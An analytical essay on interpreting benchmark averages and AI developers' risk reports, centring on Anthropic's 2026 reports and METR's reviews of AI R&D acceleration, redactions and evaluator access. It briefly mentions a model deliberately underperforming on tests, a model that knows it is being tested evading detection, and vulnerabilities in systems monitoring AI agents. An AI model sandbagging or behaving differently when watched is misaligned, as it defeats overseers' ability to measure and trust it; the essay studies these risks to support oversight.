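Judges sometimes report several numbers that have to be interpreted together. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), AI judges on a war-game panel gave each action a difficulty and a bonus. A difficulty of 17 with a bonus of 9 implies the same 65% chance of success as a difficulty of 11 with a bonus of 3, so two judges who seemed far apart agreed. In 307 of 378 rulings, taking the median difficulty and the median bonus separately gave a different result from converting each judge's pair to a probability before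 taking the median.

### Benchmark averages

A benchmark score is also an average, and its errors can run in both directions. If the questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out, which inflates its score. A weak test setup can lower the score by marking correct answers wrong or by withholding tools the model needs.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from questions about Indian financial regulation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last of 12 models under a strict scoring rule. When an AI judge could overrule the strict rule's rejections, the model tied for first with 98%. This procedure could only raise scores, because the judge could not reject answers that the strict rule had accepted. When the judge alone decided, the model came seventh. The strict rule probably underrated the model, but by less than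 the jump from last to first suggests.

Suppose two models would each score 70% on three fair tests. Model A was trained on the questions in one test and struggles with the answer format of another, and model B has neither problem.

| | Leaked test | Sound test | Test with a poor format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The averages correctly show a tie. If the organizers fix the format but don't notice the leak, model A's average rises to 77% and model A appears better. Fixing only one of two offsetting errors has made the average less accurate. Even before the fix, a customer who cared only about the kind of work in the third test would have wrongly rejected model A.

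A model that deliberately underperformed would also lower the average, and its score alone would not distinguish it from a model that lacked the ability.

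## Risk levels reported by AI developers

AI developers judge how dangerous their models are partly from benchmark scores, and some publish their conclusions in risk reports. These conclusions are much harder to check than a model's quiz answers. The disasters they concern are rare or have never happened, so there is no record of outcomes to compare them with.

### What the reports contain

Most large developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to act. This often means adding a stronger safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Some developers also state a risk level, their judgment of how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place.

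Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states its risk levels in words. Its August 2026 report covers four kinds of threat, and the company rated none of them above "low", according to a summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, which had been too favorable, apparently through an oversight. The revision followed the discovery of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that watch for requests about such weapons.

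OpenAI and Meta use "high" to mean different things. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model is "High" if its abilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI can release it once the safeguards are good enough. In Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, "high" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, and Meta commits not to release a model until that risk falls to "moderate". The same model could be "High" at OpenAI and "moderate" at Meta even if the companies agreed on all the facts.

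The average of reported risk levels depends on the numbers assigned to them. If low is 1, moderate is 2 and high is 3, one low report and one high report average to moderate. But if low means a 0.1% chance of disaster, moderate 1% and high 10%, the same two reports average to about 5%, five times the moderate level.

Developers can also choose between reporting absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk their model adds when other developers' models are already available. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for covering both. If four companies offer models that are equally useful to a terrorist, who needs only one, each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the risk. The average marginal risk is then close to zero, however large the total risk is.

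Even one company's reports may not be comparable over time. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An industry average of such claims may be meaningless, so it is too early to ask whether it is accurate. The closest thing to a common scale is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a single pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As with AI judges, comparisons between companies are fairer when the same evaluator assesses all of them.

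### Reasons to lean either way

A developer that admits to crossing a threshold may have to delay a product or pay for more safeguards, and may attract regulation. Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies hold a great deal of private information about the risks of their systems and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

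Other critics allege that AI developers exaggerate the risks. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the company and burden its rivals. Critics also allege that developers exaggerate for publicity. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, citing possible misuse, some researchers accused it of hype.

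A developer may also rate a danger highly out of ordinary caution, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. One company could have all of these motives at once, understating a danger in documents that trigger its own obligations and exaggerating it to legislators. A reader who doesn't know the direction of a company's bias can only give its report less weight. None of these accusations is evidence that a particular report is wrong.

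### The August 2026 report

The best-documented check concerns the danger that automated research will speed up the development of better AI until people can no longer control the process. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

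That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the two conditions for meeting the threshold in the July 2026 version. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

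The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

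In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered, those of July 15, were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public statement was numerically wrong by very little, if at all, but it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold of 2. If the estimate is 1.97 and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true factor is at least 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but someone who read only "not yet" could not have known that it was substantial.

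This is decent evidence that Anthropic's public summary was more reassuring than its private analysis. It isn't evidence that the company set its overall risk level too low, since METR accepted that level. It also doesn't establish a motive. A company that wanted to hide the uncertainty would be unlikely to show the private version to an outside evaluator, although it could have expected the redactions to limit the damage.

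### How fast Anthropic was moving by October

METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

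Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
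| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row better shows how much depends on the analyst's choices, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

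The shape of the trend is also debatable. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, fit the data quite well. METR's data count against a jump without later acceleration, but a jump with milder acceleration remains possible.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's pace could therefore have doubled even though AI alone had not yet doubled it. METR's estimate also describes October, when Anthropic had newer models than in July, so it can't by itself show that the August statement was false.

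METR's baseline also differs from the policy's, because METR compares the current pace with the average for a whole period, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was a fifth higher than the average, METR's factor of 2 would be only 1.67 by the policy's measure. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, still read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

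Readers can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

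Anthropic's position changed quickly. In the week of METR's publication, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Expectations are enough to meet the threshold under the policy. Anthropic did not concede that it had already met the threshold in August.

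### The February 2026 report

METR had found a different weakness in Anthropic's previous report, where the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

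Small samples are a serious problem when the worrying answer is rare. If 16 people all say no, the share of similar people who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Asking more people would narrow that range but would not remove a bias they all share.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A "no" probably meant that the model could not do the work, so the mistake would have made the results look slightly more reassuring. METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which was the subject of the later dispute.

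METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The risk level was therefore probably right, but the report didn't show this. An analyst who scored only the final rating would count it as a success and learn little about how reliable Anthropic's next rating would be.

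METR had similar reservations about an earlier document on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In March 2026 it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a model that knew it was being tested (METR, 2026). METR had already seen some minor misbehavior that the tests missed.

### Looking for overstatement

Staff may overstate how much AI helps them. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

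In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October 2026. That figure would be six times METR's estimate if it measured how fast the company's models were improving, but it may not be too high as a measure of individual work. Cotra reasons that if AI doubled overall progress, it must have made the search for better algorithms two to three times faster, because progress also depends on growth in computing power, which had not sped up. The search needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of the search's speedup, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easy discoveries are gone.

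The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker than it looks because it depends on assuming that labor counts for half of the search. Before allowing for harder discoveries, the required speedup would be about three to five times if labor counted for two thirds, and 8 to 27 times if it counted for a third. The calculation can't confirm the polls, but it shows that they could be right, so they aren't good evidence of overstatement.

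Precautionary classifications need separate treatment. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

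Suppose a developer thinks that each of ten models has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and three of them are. Safeguards cost $1 million per model, and leaving a dangerous model without them costs $10 million on average. Safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%, so the developer applies them to all ten. Their use shows only that the developer put the chance above 10%. An analyst who took it as a claim that the model is dangerous would count seven overstatements, even though the developer's beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

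It is hard to find a clear case of outsiders testing a developer's formal risk rating and showing it was too high. GPT-2 comes fairly close. OpenAI released the full model nine months after its first warning and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests the danger was smaller than many readers of the warning had feared. But OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, and people might have misused the model more if it had been available sooner.

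Forecasts are no easier to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. A RAND study published in January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found that language models made no statistically significant difference to how workable teams' attack plans were. RAND tested models from 2023 and Amodei was talking about later ones, so the study did not refute his warning, although some people thought it did.

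The evidence for opposite biases between developers is thin. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, contains five reviews of developers' risk reports, and all five concern Anthropic. They document faults in reasoning and presentation, mostly erring toward reassurance, but can't show which way other companies err. Comparing developers by the number of documented faults would also make the most open company look the worst, because reviewers have little to criticize when a developer publishes little.

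METR has tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it found new vulnerabilities in both. These results are consistent with both companies having overstated how well their monitoring worked, but they don't establish that either did, because nearly every security test finds some vulnerability.

### Four developers that all report 3%

Suppose four AI developers each reported a 3% yearly probability of a serious incident. Developers don't usually publish such probabilities, and all the figures here are invented.

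| Developer | Reported chance | True chance | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1% | +2 |
| B | 3% | 1% | +2 |
| C | 3% | 1% | +2 |
| D | 3% | 9% | −6 |
| Average | 3% | 3% | 0 |

An insurer covering all four developers could use these reports to set its reserves, because they imply the correct total of 12 incidents per hundred years. A regulator that had to step in whenever a developer's risk exceeded 5% would need to act on D, but none of the reported risks is above 5%. Lowering the threshold to 2% would make the regulator step in for all four, including three whose actual risk is well below 5%.

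Waiting for incidents would also be a poor way to find the dangerous developer, D. Over ten years, there is a 39% chance that D has no incident and a 26% chance that at least one of the others does. A hundred answers from each group were enough to tell apart the groups of people who all claimed 70% confidence, but each developer produces only one outcome a year, and every incident may be a disaster. The regulator therefore has to look at how each developer operates.

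### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-person team from METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished material and publish their reasoned conclusions. They should not own shares in the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

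These terms are better than the earlier ones. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, for its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

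Anthropic redacted nothing from that review. It redacted far more from the acceleration assessment, which METR had started before the new terms were announced, because METR had seen far more secret information. Deeper access makes an evaluator's verdict better informed but can also make it harder for anyone else to check. The right to disclose that redactions exist, and whether they affect the conclusions, is therefore valuable. Without it, readers might have mistaken the public benchmark figures for METR's whole case.

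Some of the remaining weaknesses have little to do with publication. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models for its assessment, so it depended on Anthropic's records and on what staff told it. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions might jeopardize its future access. Its criticism suggests that it remained independent, but an evaluator that needs a company's invitation always risks losing access. Evaluators could also make staff more guarded, as the state auditors did with IT managers. Agreeing in advance on what to disclose might help.

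Governments could get access without an invitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. That would let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions, without revealing it to competitors.

Under voluntary access, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and better publication rights can't solve this. If A, B and C let evaluators in and D refuses, the evaluators will find that the first three overstated their risk and correct each figure to 1%, while D's report stays at 3%. The average reported risk then falls from 3%, the true average, to 1.5%, and the 5% trigger still doesn't fire.
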